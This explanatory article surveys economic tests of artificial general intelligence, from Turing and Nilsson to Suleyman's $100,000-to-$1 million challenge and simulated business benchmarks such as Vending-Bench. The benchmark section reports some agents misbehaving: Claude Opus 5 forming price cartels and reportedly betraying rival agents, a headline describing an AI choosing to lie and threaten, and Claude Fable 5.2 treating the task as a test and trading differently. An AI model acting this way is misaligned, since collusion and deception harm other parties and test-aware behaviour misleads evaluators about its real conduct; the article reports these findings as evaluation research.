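# Economic tests of artificial general intelligence: can an AI turn capital into profit unaided?

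## Why anyone would test an AI by what it earns

METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives the common definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a hypothetical system that would match or exceed human capabilities across the vast majority of cognitive tasks, but notes that sources vary. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI,’*, pointed out that several companies with a combined market value of more than $1 trillion say they are racing towards AGI, although the term has no universally accepted definition.

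One way to measure AGI is to score mental faculties such as memory, reasoning and attention separately, as researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in March 2026. Another is to use an economic criterion, which is any test or definition of AGI that refers to money earned or paid work done. Economic criteria are appealing partly because employers and customers already judge workers by results, without a theory of how those workers think. A bank balance is also harder to dispute than an opinion on whether a machine understands.

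### The Turing test and its critics

The best-known test of machine intelligence uses conversation. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a parlour game. An interrogator sits apart from a man and a woman, exchanges typed messages with both, and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In most later versions, a judge chats by text with one person and one machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably pick out the person.

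Turing chose typed text to separate physical from intellectual capacities, and saw no point in penalising a machine for lacking human skin. The players may boast about their skills as much as they please, but the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations". That rule is the weak point for anyone who wants to know what a machine can do, because a judge can ask the machine how to run a shop but cannot watch it do so.

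Turing expected the questioning to cover almost any field of human endeavour, and his examples include a chess problem and an addition sum. In practice, judges are less demanding. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, analysed 1,023 games in which an interrogator had five minutes with one person and one AI system. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, but only 36% of the time without that persona. The model had the same knowledge in both conditions, so the gap reflects how convincingly it acted human.

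The result has since held up outside English. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Turing test in Finland, where the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were 17 right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided, though the sample is too small to exclude a modest advantage for the judges.

Ng (2026), a prominent AI researcher, recalled in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* that simulating human typing errors helped programs fool the judges in the Loebner Prize, a competition that ran the Turing test. He argued that developers now want systems that do useful work, so a test should measure work. Suleyman (2023), a co-founder of DeepMind, had made a similar case in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, when language models were close to passing the Turing test. He distinguished what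 an AI can say from what it can achieve in the world, and proposed telling one to turn $100,000 into $1 million through online retail.

The conversational test still has some economic meaning. Jones and Bergen describe it as a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a system can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. That matters a good deal in jobs that consist of talking to people, and much less for buying stock or keeping accounts.

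### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, proposed an "employment test" that would replace the conversation in Turing's test with paid work. To pass, programs would have to be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Nilsson proposed to measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. Unlike the single pass or fail of Turing's test, this score can rise gradually over decades.

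In a later history of the field, Nilsson (2010) explained that by "jobs" he meant skilled and unskilled labour as well as managerial and office work. *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008), a set of lecture slides, gives 22 examples from a public list of more than 1,500 jobs, including financial examiner, paralegal, computer programmer, dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide and marriage counsellor. A program that can act only through a computer could therefore never score 100%, however intelligent it was. Many later economic criteria consider only work that someone can do through a computer.

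Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult. He replied by asking what else human-level AI could mean, since humans do all of those things, an answer that Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes at length. The answer is fair for humanity as a whole, but no individual does all of them. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) conceded that probably no single person could pass the vocational exams for a long list of important jobs. It argued that many unusually able people could pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each, and that a machine with general intelligence would learn each job much faster than they could. On that reading, the employment test measures the ability to learn jobs as much as the ability to do them on the first day.

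Nilsson first proposed that programs should perform human jobs. MIRI noted that Nilsson then relaxed this to require only that people be able to automate a job, whether or not anyone has done so. One reason was that many jobs disappear by themselves, as making buggy whips did. The change also keeps the test from depending on employers' decisions. If a machine could do a paralegal's work but law firms prefer to hire people, the job still counts as one that can be automated.

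Even so, a high fraction of jobs done by machines would not show whether one system had learned them all or engineers had built a separate specialised program for each. MIRI gave reasons to take the second possibility seriously. A machine may do a person's job by a method that is of no use for any other job. In 1958 leading AI researchers thought that a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human intellect, but the chess machines that later beat the best human players could do nothing else. Similarly, Google's early driverless car relied on precise maps that its makers had prepared in advance.

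### Agents, benchmarks and profit

In these tests, an agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a bank account. A system that finds a supplier, sends it a letter, reads the reply and places the order is acting as an agent, but a chatbot that only drafts the letter is not.

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers apply in the same way to different systems to compare them. Benchmarks are inexpensive to repeat, but Ng observed that developers end up tuning their models to the published tasks, at least indirectly, and that any fixed set of tasks covers only a narrow part of intelligence.

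Revenue is the money that comes in from sales, and profit is what remains after costs. One of those costs is the computing that runs the AI itself, which is easy to overlook because it does not appear on the shop's invoices. Suppose an agent sells 100 mugs at $12 each, for revenue of $1,200. The mugs cost $700 and the advertising $150, which leaves $350. If running the model for the month costs $100, the business makes a profit of $250, but if it costs $400, the business loses $50 with the same customers and the same decisions. Anyone reading a claim about an agent's earnings should check which of these figures it refers to.

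The gap between revenue and profit can be very large. According to Kahn, OpenAI reportedly told investors that it had $13 billion in revenue in 2025, yet it burned through $8 billion in cash that year.

### Three kinds of economic criterion

Economic criteria for AGI fall into three groups. Some measure profit from capital, as Suleyman proposed. Others measure the share of valuable work that machines can do. The best-known example besides Nilsson's test is OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The rest measure whether a system matches professionals on a sample of occupational tasks. The three groups differ in what the system receives at the start and in what counts as success.

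| Criterion | What the system receives | What counts as success | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from capital | A sum of money, a time limit and access to a market | The money grows to a stated amount | Suleyman's test |
| Share of valuable work | In principle, every kind of job that people do for pay | Machines can do a stated share of it, to a human standard or better | Nilsson's employment test; OpenAI's charter |
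| Parity on sampled tasks | A limited set of work tasks, with the materials a professional would have | The work is as good as a skilled person's | Ng's Turing-AGI Test |

Profit from capital is the simplest test to score, since it needs neither a panel of judges nor a list of jobs. It is also the narrowest, because the result depends on one business in one market. One of several variants measures a company's value instead of its profit. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, when an AI could start a technology company and grow it to be worth $1 billion. Huang said that this was possible now and that AGI had been achieved, then added that the company would not have to stay that valuable. Kahn, who reported the exchange, noted that few AI researchers accept such a definition, since building a successful business may not require the full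 range of human abilities. Investors can also put a high price on a company that has never made a profit.

A 2023 contract between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. This variant is less like Suleyman's test than it looks, because the profits would include whatever an AI's owners earn by selling access to it, and human managers and sales staff would do much of the selling. In Suleyman's test, the AI does the trading itself, and people only approve certain steps.

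The share of valuable work an AI can do is closer to what most people mean by general intelligence, because breadth is part of the definition, but it is hard to measure in practice. Nobody can try out a system in more than 1,500 occupations, and someone must first decide whether to count job titles, workers or wages. Counting titles gives geographers the same weight as retail salespeople, although far more people work in retail sales.

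The obvious solution is to test machines on a sample of jobs. MIRI suggested drawing up a standard list of economically important jobs and giving machines the vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for an American commercial driver's licence. In Ng's version, a judge designs several days of work that can be done on a computer with internet access. The candidate, human or machine, might train as a call centre operator, then take calls and receive feedback. The judge does not reveal the task in advance, so developers cannot prepare for it. Matching humans on such tasks is evidence about the quality of a machine's work, but the tests leave out much of what a business has to do to earn from that work, such as finding the customer, agreeing a price and collecting the money.

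A system could therefore meet one criterion and fail the others. For example, a trading program might multiply its capital but be unable to answer a telephone, and a system that drafts contracts as well as a solicitor might never attract a client.

### Three possible causes of success or failure

Whenever an AI earns money, or fails to, the same question arises: is the cause its general capability, deployment friction or market conditions?

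General capability is how many kinds of task a system can do and how well it does them. An agent running an online card shop might forget that it has already reordered stock, order again, and end the month with boxes it cannot sell. A competent shopkeeper in the same position would have made money, so the loss counts against the agent.

Deployment friction covers the legal, institutional and practical obstacles that keep a capable system from doing or selling work. For example, an agent's sound bid for an office cleaning contract could lapse because the bank will open an account only for a person or a registered company. Suleyman allowed for this by letting a human open the bank account and sign the documents. Hernández-Orallo, an AI researcher writing for the OECD, distinguished more generally between what AI will be able to do and what people will allow it to do.

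Market conditions, meaning demand, competition, prices and luck, can change an agent's revenue even when its ability stays the same. For example, an agent that sells umbrellas might have its best week of the year because it rained.

The causes of a profit or loss are hard to separate afterward because they all show up in the same figure. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue more generally that the link between an AGI system's properties and its effects is tenuous and depends greatly on the environment where people use it. If that is right, a profit or loss is evidence about the agent and its surroundings together, and only a comparison can separate the two. Researchers can give the same business to a person, or run the same agent many times and see how much the results vary. They can also simulate the business in software,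 where every agent faces the same rules of demand and no bank refuses an account. Differences in profit there come mostly from the agents, though the customers are simulated too.

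## Suleyman's test: turning $100,000 into $1 million

### The instruction and the help it allows

In July 2023, Suleyman proposed testing an AI by giving it a single instruction: "make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months", starting from an investment of $100,000. He called this the Modern Turing Test. It comes from *The Coming Wave*, which he published that September with Michael Bhaskar. The book names Amazon as the place to sell, in a passage that appears in akos.ma's *Notes about The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman*.

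The AI chooses its own method. Suleyman expected it to research and design products, deal with manufacturers and logistics hubs, negotiate contracts and run marketing campaigns. These steps depend on one another. For example, the factory's price limits what the shop can charge, which in turn limits what it can spend on advertising. He wrote that models such as GPT-4 could already outline a strategy and draft some copy, but that an AI would have to do far more than that to pass.

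Information Age's *A new Turing test should see if AI can make money* describes a March 2023 experiment in which the writer Jackson Fall gave GPT-4 a budget of $100 and asked it to act as an entrepreneur called HustleGPT. The model told Fall to buy a cheap web address and set up a site about eco-friendly products, with blog posts linking to shops such as Amazon. Fall carried out the model's advice, whereas Suleyman wanted the AI to do the work itself.

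The human's part in Suleyman's test is larger than many retellings suggest, since it includes approvals at "various points" as well as the bank account and the signatures. In a September 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Suleyman called this condition "very significant" and said that the human would register the company and manage the bank account. Someone who manages the account can stop any payment, so a pass would not show that an AI can turn capital into profit entirely unaided.

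### Why Suleyman places ACI before AGI

Suleyman called a system that could pass the test artificial capable intelligence (ACI), meaning AI that can achieve complex goals with minimal oversight. He placed ACI between AGI, which he considered speculative and expected at "some hazy point in the future", and the machine learning already used in phones and chatbots. He thought these two dominated the debate in 2023.

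He expected ACI sooner because many of its ingredients already existed. Programs could write text and generate images well. AutoGPT, an early agent program, could link several tasks together, and the LangChain toolkit helped developers connect language models to other software. He listed hierarchical planning among the missing pieces, which means breaking a goal into subgoals and fitting them into one process. An AI would also need a reliable memory and up-to-date databases of things like components. These are hard engineering problems, but a system could solve them well enough to run a shop and still be unable to do much of the intellectual work that people do.

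He also thought ACI would matter greatly even if AGI never arrived, because so many business tasks require only a computer. Once an AI passed the test, he expected companies to use such systems to sell, hire, plan and lobby, with a small team of human managers checking the work. He thought the same abilities could help someone win an election or take control of a rival's computer systems. He therefore described the test as a warning of a new phase, and wrote that there should be a discussion, and probably a pause, before anyone launched such a system.

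By Suleyman's account, passing the test would demonstrate artificial capable intelligence (ACI), not AGI. It would be evidence about AGI only to the extent that running a shop and other intellectual work require the same abilities.

### Forecasts from 2023 to 2026

Suleyman's forecasts are hard to compare because the amount of human help, and even the target, varied. In the July 2023 essay, he wrote that something like this could be "as little as two years away". Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated*, an article about the forthcoming book, made the firmer claim that he thought AI would pass within two years.

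Bayesian Investor's review of Suleyman's book *The Coming Wave* (2023) quotes him as expecting an AI to pass the test within a year with a few minor human interventions, and probably within three to five years with full autonomy. Counting from the book's publication, that means by 2024 with help and between 2026 and 2028 without it. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked Suleyman how a two-year forecast fitted with his view that there would be no need to slow AI down for about ten years. Suleyman replied that the two-year forecast had assumed minor human oversight. Inflection AI, the company he then ran, was not working on autonomous systems.

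At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, Suleyman said that the capabilities would arrive within five years, "certainly before the end of the decade". This claim was stronger in one way, since he expected them to be widely available and very cheap by then, perhaps even as open-source software. But the target was lower. *Google DeepMind cofounder says AI can act like an entrepreneur and inventor* (Mok, 2024) reported that the AI now had to market, manufacture and sell a product for profit, with no mention of $1 million, so any profit would qualify.

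By December 2025 Suleyman was head of Microsoft AI, and Microsoft was moving from apps and browsers towards agents. In an interview for the podcast *Moonshots EP 216* (2025), he expected agents to multiply a $100,000 investment by ten within two years, by about 2027. He had also put the test perhaps two years away in mid-2023, so the date had slipped. The book's one-year forecast had failed too, at least by his own reckoning, since he still spoke of a pass as in the future. As of December 2026, neither the 2027 date nor the book's range for full autonomy had passed.

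When Suleyman restated the test in January 2026, he added that the money must be made legally. *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) quoted him asking whether an agent can "legally" turn $100,000 into $1 million, and reported that he saw ACI as the next big milestone on the way to AGI. The legal condition rules out some quick routes to the target, such as selling counterfeits or taking payment for goods that never arrive. However, the quoted question doesn't mention online retail or a time limit, both of which make the original test much harder.

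### Sales, capital or profit

The phrase "make $1 million" has at least three readings. It could mean that customers have paid the business $1 million in total. It could mean that the business ends with $1 million in capital, including the original stake. Or it could mean that the business earns $1 million in profit, which would leave it with $1.1 million including the stake.

Suleyman and reporters have described the target differently. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* describes it as a $1 million profit. The January 2026 wording, about turning $100,000 into $1 million, best fits the reading that $1 million is the final amount, including the starting money. In the Moonshots interview, Suleyman spoke of "a 10X return on investment". Strictly, return on investment is profit divided by the amount invested, so a tenfold return would be $1 million in profit.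 But many investors use the phrase loosely to mean final money divided by starting money, in which case a tenfold return requires only $900,000 in profit.

A simple model of a shop shows how much the choice matters. In each cycle the agent spends all its money on stock, shipping, advertising and fees, sells everything, and puts the proceeds into the next cycle. The net return, r, is the profit from a cycle as a share of the money the agent had at its start. After n cycles the business has

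$100,000 × (1 + r)^n

If ordering, making, shipping and selling a batch of goods takes six weeks, an agent can complete four cycles in just under six months. To turn $100,000 into $1 million, it needs a net return of about 78% per cycle, since 1.78^4 ≈ 10. Its money would grow to about $178,000, then $316,000, then $562,000, then $1 million. The agent would also have to sell nearly six times as much in the last cycle as in the first without its margin falling.

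A return of 10% per cycle would be excellent for an ordinary investor, who would more than double their money in a year. The shop's total sales would pass $1 million in the seventh cycle, when its total profit would be only about $95,000. Its capital would not reach $1 million until the 25th cycle, almost three years after it opened.

| What has to reach $1 million | Net return needed per cycle, over four cycles | Cycle in which a 10% return gets there |
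|---|---|---|
| Total sales | about 40% | 7th |
| Capital, including the stake | about 78% | 25th |
| Profit on top of the stake | about 82% | 26th |

The two stricter readings differ in whether the $1 million includes the original $100,000, which makes little difference. Counting sales instead makes the test far easier and less meaningful. A shop that repeatedly spent the $100,000 on stock and sold it all at cost would reach $1 million in sales in its tenth cycle without making any profit.

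The length of a cycle matters as much as the return. If each cycle took one week instead of six, the shop with a 10% return would reach $1 million after 25 weeks. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Suleyman imagined the AI finding a drop shipper, a supplier that sends goods straight to the customer, so the seller holds no stock. This can shorten the cycle to days, because the seller pays for each item only after someone has ordered it. An agent might therefore do better with fast-selling products than with high-margin ones.

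### What else the wording leaves open

Suleyman did not specify who pays for the computing. If running the agent costs $500 a day, the bill over 26 weeks would be $91,000, and deducting it would turn a final balance of $1.05 million into a failure. The cost would matter most at the start, because the first six weeks would take $21,000 of the initial $100,000 that could otherwise have grown with the business. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, pointed out that the losses Andon Labs published in December 2026 for 15 AI-run businesses exclude computing costs.

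The permission for a human to "approve various points" is also vague. A manager who rejects nine product ideas and approves the tenth has, in effect, chosen the product, even though the AI proposed it. One reader of the electronics site Hackaday predicted that most people would cheat by having a human follow the AI's instructions, which is how HustleGPT worked. By contrast, Peter Diamandis, the entrepreneur who interviewed Suleyman for Moonshots, asked in Metatrends' *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously* whether an agent could do it "without you lifting a finger", a stricter condition than any in the essay.

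The test also sets no limit on the number of attempts. Hackaday's writer noted that even people who have made $1 million often sell their companies and start new ones that fail, and asked how often an AI would have to succeed. If one success is enough, a developer can start many shops and publicise the best one, which may have succeeded only by luck.

Finally, Suleyman did not say who would judge the test, and Diamandis has already presented one agent, Truth Terminal, as proof that the feat is possible. The researcher Andy Ayrey released Truth Terminal, an AI that posted on the social network X, in mid-2024. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin. Truth Terminal later promoted a meme coin, a crypto token whose price depends mainly on jokes and attention, and the value of the AI's wallet rose to more than $1 million.

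Truth Terminal started with half of Suleyman's stake, and its holdings were eventually worth more than 20 times that amount, so it comes close to passing the version of the test in which only the return matters. It clearly fails the version in the essay, because it designed no product, dealt with no manufacturer and sold nothing on a retail platform. Its fortune was also the market value of its tokens, not cash from customers. Because the test has no agreed judge, anyone who wants to announce a pass can choose the wording that suits the case.

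### A version precise enough to run

The following rules settle these questions while staying close to the essay.

1. A human registers a company, opens its bank account and pays in $100,000. The company may use suppliers' ordinary payment terms, but it takes no loans, gifts or further investment.
2. The agent has 26 weeks.
3. It sells goods to the public through retail websites that are open to any seller. Trading in shares, currencies or crypto tokens does not count, and neither do sales to the AI's developer or its staff and investors.
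4. A human signs documents and approves or refuses an action when the law, the bank or safety requires it. This person never suggests a product, price or supplier, and logs every decision. The company pays for their time at a market wage.
5. The company pays for all the agent's computing at the public price.
6. After week 26 an accountant waits 60 days for returns and disputed payments, then deducts any unpaid bills and sales tax. Unsold stock counts for nothing. To reach the target, the company must have at least $1 million in cash before tax on its profits.
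7. The developer registers five runs in advance, using the same model and instructions, and publishes the results of all five. The agent passes if at least three runs reach the target.
8. An accountant and a lawyer who are independent of the developer check the books, the advertising and the safety of the products. A run that made its money by breaking the law fails.

Some of these numbers are arbitrary. Twenty-six weeks is a generous reading of "a few months", and another organiser might reasonably ask for two successes in three runs. Fixing the numbers before the first sale is more important than finding the ideal ones. The target follows the capital reading, which is closest to Suleyman's most recent wording.

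The fourth rule is the hardest to enforce. An approver who knows the retail trade can steer the agent just by refusing things, and the log would show only a series of refusals. Organisers could require a written legal or safety reason for each refusal and have the independent lawyer review the reasons. They could also run the test with no human involved after the company is set up. That would be closer to full autonomy, which the book expected two to four years after success with minor help.

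The test would be expensive, since five runs need $500,000 in stakes and a poor agent could lose most of it. A result would also take about eight months, including the wait for returns, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Researchers therefore have good reason to use smaller stakes or simulated customers, though neither shows whether an agent can manage a business that has to grow tenfold.

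### The objection that most people would fail

Critics responded as soon as the first reports of the book appeared. Gizmodo mocked the test as a product of the technology industry's obsession with wealth. Hackaday's writer also found it "particularly capitalistic" and argued that most people would not count as intelligent by this measure either. The writer added that a spreadsheet script that studied the performance of mutual funds could probably pass the test, given enough time, but nobody would call it intelligent.

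The original conditions rule out the spreadsheet example. At a return of 8% a year, $100,000 takes about 30 years to become $1 million, which exceeds the time limit, and the requirement to sell through a retail platform also excludes it. The example does work against the January 2026 wording, which has neither condition, because an index fund held for long enough would pass.

The point about people is harder to dismiss, because few shopkeepers could earn 78% on their capital four times in a row, and failing to do so does not show that they lack general intelligence. But Suleyman wrote in his essay that the test is meant to show only whether a machine can make a meaningful impact in the world, not whether it is "intelligent as such". At Davos he went further and called the term "intelligence" a distraction.

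This answers the objection, but if the test does not measure intelligence, a failure reveals little about how far an AI is from AGI, because a system that matched an ordinary person at every intellectual task would probably fail too. A pass would be more informative, because it would show exceptional ability in business. Wiblin observed that it would involve a wide range of activities and seemingly superhuman performance, "at least when it comes to the bottom line".

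A single pass mark also hides most differences between agents. An agent that turned $100,000 into $150,000 in six months would have done better than many human shopkeepers, but it would fail the test, as would an agent that lost everything. Recording each agent's final capital as a multiple of its starting capital, here 1.5 and zero, would show the difference.

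## Simulated businesses: what agents earn when the market is software

A simulated business test gives an agent a company whose customers, suppliers and money exist only in software. A simulated year usually costs less than $1,000 in computing, far less than the money at stake in Suleyman's test, and nobody gets hurt if the agent sells something dangerous. By November 2026, agents in three simulators had passed Suleyman's target of ten times the starting money. In one of the three, the best agent averaged 33 times its starting money.

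### One vending machine for a year

The best known of these tests is *Vending-Bench 2*, by Andon Labs, a research group that puts AI models in charge of businesses. The agent starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco. It searches the internet for wholesalers and emails them. Replies arrive overnight, so each round of haggling takes at least a day. The goods it orders arrive at a separate storage space, and the agent uses a tool to move them into the machine.

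The agent also sets the prices. The simulator then uses the price, the day of the week, the season and the weather to calculate how much customers buy. Card payments reach the bank account within a day, but the agent has to collect any cash from the machine.

The machine's location costs $2 a day, or $730 over the year. That is more than the starting balance, so an agent that did nothing would run out of money within 250 days. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. Otherwise the score is the bank balance after a year, and leftover stock doesn't count. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the agent produces 60 to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

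None of these steps is difficult, but the agent has to keep doing all of them for a year. Backlund and Petersson built the first version of the test, *Vending-Bench* (February 2025), to find out whether agents could. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules or forgot what they had ordered. Some fell into what *Vending-Bench* calls "meltdown" loops, straying from the task and rarely recovering.

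Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between these failures and the point at which the agent's context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) filled up, so a larger window alone would probably not have helped. A single good run was also a poor guide to a model's ability, since the same model might ruin the business on its next attempt.

For the second version, Andon Labs added problems it had met when AI models ran real vending machines. Some suppliers now quote unreasonable prices or try to switch the goods after the agent agrees to buy, and even honest suppliers bargain hard. Deliveries can arrive late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. Andon Labs also made some things easier by adding note and reminder tools and telling agents exactly how it would score them. Scores from the two versions are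 therefore not comparable.

### How much the best agents earn

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the Andon Labs leaderboard with an average of $15,514.70 over five runs, 31 times its starting capital. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was second with $11,181.87. On 24 September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three newer models. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, averaged $14,428 over six runs.

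By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken the lead with $16,484.21, about 33 times its starting capital, according to a Chinese news item, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It led GPT-6 Astra by $970, less than the $1,074 margin Andon Labs gives on either side of Astra's average, so another round of runs could easily reverse their order.

According to Andon Labs, the leading models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of the breakdowns seen in 2025, and buy their stock cheaply by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers.

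These balances leave out the cost of running the models. Andon Labs estimated that a simulated year cost $810 for GPT-6 Astra, which is more than the business started with, and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. If the businesses had to pay these costs, Astra would finish with about $14,700 and Sol with about $14,300, and the difference would shrink from $1,087 to $381.

Even the best agents earn far less than Andon Labs believes is possible. It estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the year, according to *Vending-Bench 2*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Gemini 4 Carbon's balance is about 26% of that. The $63,000 is an estimate of good play, not an average of human results, so it does not show that an ordinary person would beat the agents. Andon Labs also fitted a straight line to the best scores over time, and the line rises by $822 a month.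 At that rate, agents would need almost five more years to reach $63,000, but progress may not stay linear.

A low balance can have causes other than poor business skill. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked 12th in November, with $9,628.48. 新智元 reported that the model identified the task as a test and recalled the paper that describes how the simulator sets demand for each product. It treated a supplier's closure as a possible trap and customer complaints as exam questions. It was partly right, since the published rules mention dishonest suppliers and sudden refund requests.

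Fable 5.2 placed small orders that did not qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thought the model's reluctance to take risks explained only part of the poor result. The balance does not show how the model would have traded if it had believed the money was real.

### When agents compete with each other

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can undercut each other, trade goods or cooperate, but each one has its own score. Andon Labs ran four games between three models, and GPT-6 Sol won three of them.

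| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

All three agents earned less than they had alone, even though they used the same models. With only four games, some of the difference may be chance, but two of the three earned a quarter less, which suggests that a good part of an agent's balance depends on who else is selling nearby.

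Some agents tried to avoid competing. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its Arena games. *Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana y eligió mentir, amenazar* (Miranda, 2026) reports that Opus 5 also betrayed rival agents to earn more. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Price fixing between real businesses is illegal in most countries, so cartel profits would not count under Suleyman's 2026 wording, which requires the agent to make the money legally.

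### Larger simulated companies

In 2026, four groups of researchers published simulators of businesses that have staff, product development or advertising, none of which a vending machine has.

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a start-up with $200,000 and eight employees to run for a year. The agent picks contracts from a marketplace, assigns employees to them and must finish each job by its deadline. About a third of the clients are dishonest. After the agent accepts a job from one of them, the work grows to at least three times the stated amount, and the agent almost always misses the deadline. It can identify these clients only from its own failures, and it has to write their names down to remember them because it sees only the last 20 turns of its history.

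Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the 12 models, averaging $1.27 million over three runs, or 6.4 times its starting capital. Seven models lost money on average, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one run, Sonnet wrote itself a sensible rule to handle one job at a time, then accepted four jobs on the next turn. He et al. concluded that such agents can work out a good strategy but fail to follow it.

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a company that sells software subscriptions. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent has 500 days to set prices, buy advertising, improve the product and negotiate with large clients. The agent cannot see how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay, so it has to infer both from sales records and simulated social media posts.

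Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. Only three models finished any run with more than $1 million. In their best runs, Claude Fable 5 finished with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt in its other two runs, both around day 190, so its average would be about $3.8 million if a bankruptcy counts as zero.

A simple program that used no language model finished with $15.8 million, more than any agent. It keeps prices fixed, concentrates advertising and product development on a few groups of customers, and adjusts computing capacity to recent use. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Chen and colleagues chose the program's settings by trying many combinations in the simulator and keeping the best, while the agents had no such trial runs. Still, the program's success shows that a simple plan works well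 in this market, and that none of the agents found one as good.

*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) simulates a shop that buys from suppliers and sells to business customers in several countries, using products and prices from Alibaba.com. The agent starts with $80,000 and has 30 simulated days, which include a full year of seasons and festivals. It needs permits to sell in some markets and pays rising fines for selling without them. Ten sales without a permit cost at least $20,000, a quarter of the starting capital.

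Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average of the 15 models, $188,488 over ten runs, or 2.4 times the starting capital. Across all models, 51% of runs lost money, and only four models kept their starting capital intact in every run. The weakest, MiniMax M2.5, paid an average of $51,750 in fines. The researchers' own best strategy made $436,195. It used only information that the agents could see, but the researchers knew which parts were worth watching.

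*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online retail business and is the closest of the four to Suleyman's test. The agent starts with 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000) and has 365 days to trade through up to four online shops. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with an average of 1,431,425 yuan over five runs, 14 times its starting capital. Claude Fable 5 came second with 8 times. An agent can therefore reach Suleyman's tenfold target in a simulated online market, at least when it has a year instead of a few months.

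Ten of the 90 runs in E-Commerce Bench ended in bankruptcy. The agent pays for stock immediately, but the platform holds the money from a sale for nine days after shipping, and the agent must then withdraw it. In one example from Fan and colleagues, an order brought in its first cash on day 16. Two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were bankrupt by day 17, before they had received any revenue. On 66 of the days when an agent's bank account was overdrawn, its wallet on the platform already held enough to cover the shortfall.

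| Simulator | Start | Simulated time | Runs per model | Best result | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | $500 | 1 year | 5 or 6 | $16,484 (average) | 33 |
| YC-Bench | $200,000 | 1 year | 3 | $1.27 million (average) | 6.4 |
| CEO-Bench | $1 million | 500 days | 3 | $12.6 million (best run) | 12.6 |
| Business Arena | $80,000 | 30 days | 10 | $188,488 (average) | 2.4 |
| E-Commerce Bench | ¥100,000 | 365 days | 5 | ¥1,431,425 (average) | 14 |

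### Why the multiples are not comparable

It is tempting to read the last column of the table as a ranking, with vending machines as the business that AI does best. But the designers of a simulator decide how much money there is to earn in it. Suppose a market allows a good agent to make a profit of at most P in the time available, and the starting capital S is enough to reach that limit. The highest possible multiple is then

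1 + P/S

A smaller stake gives a higher multiple for the same profit. Gemini 4 Carbon started with $500 and made a profit of about $16,000 from one vending machine, so it ended with about 33 times its stake. The same profit would have given a multiple of 4.2 on a $5,000 stake and 1.16 on Suleyman's $100,000. Extra money might help an agent fill the machine sooner, but one machine can sell only so many drinks. The agent would have needed dozens of machines to use $100,000 well, and the simulator has only one.

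Designers also decide how many customers there are. In E-Commerce Bench, a fixed formula calculates demand from the price, the season, promotions and the shop's reputation, and then reduces it according to the capacity of the market. In simplified form, a product that would otherwise sell d units a day sells

d × c / (c + d)

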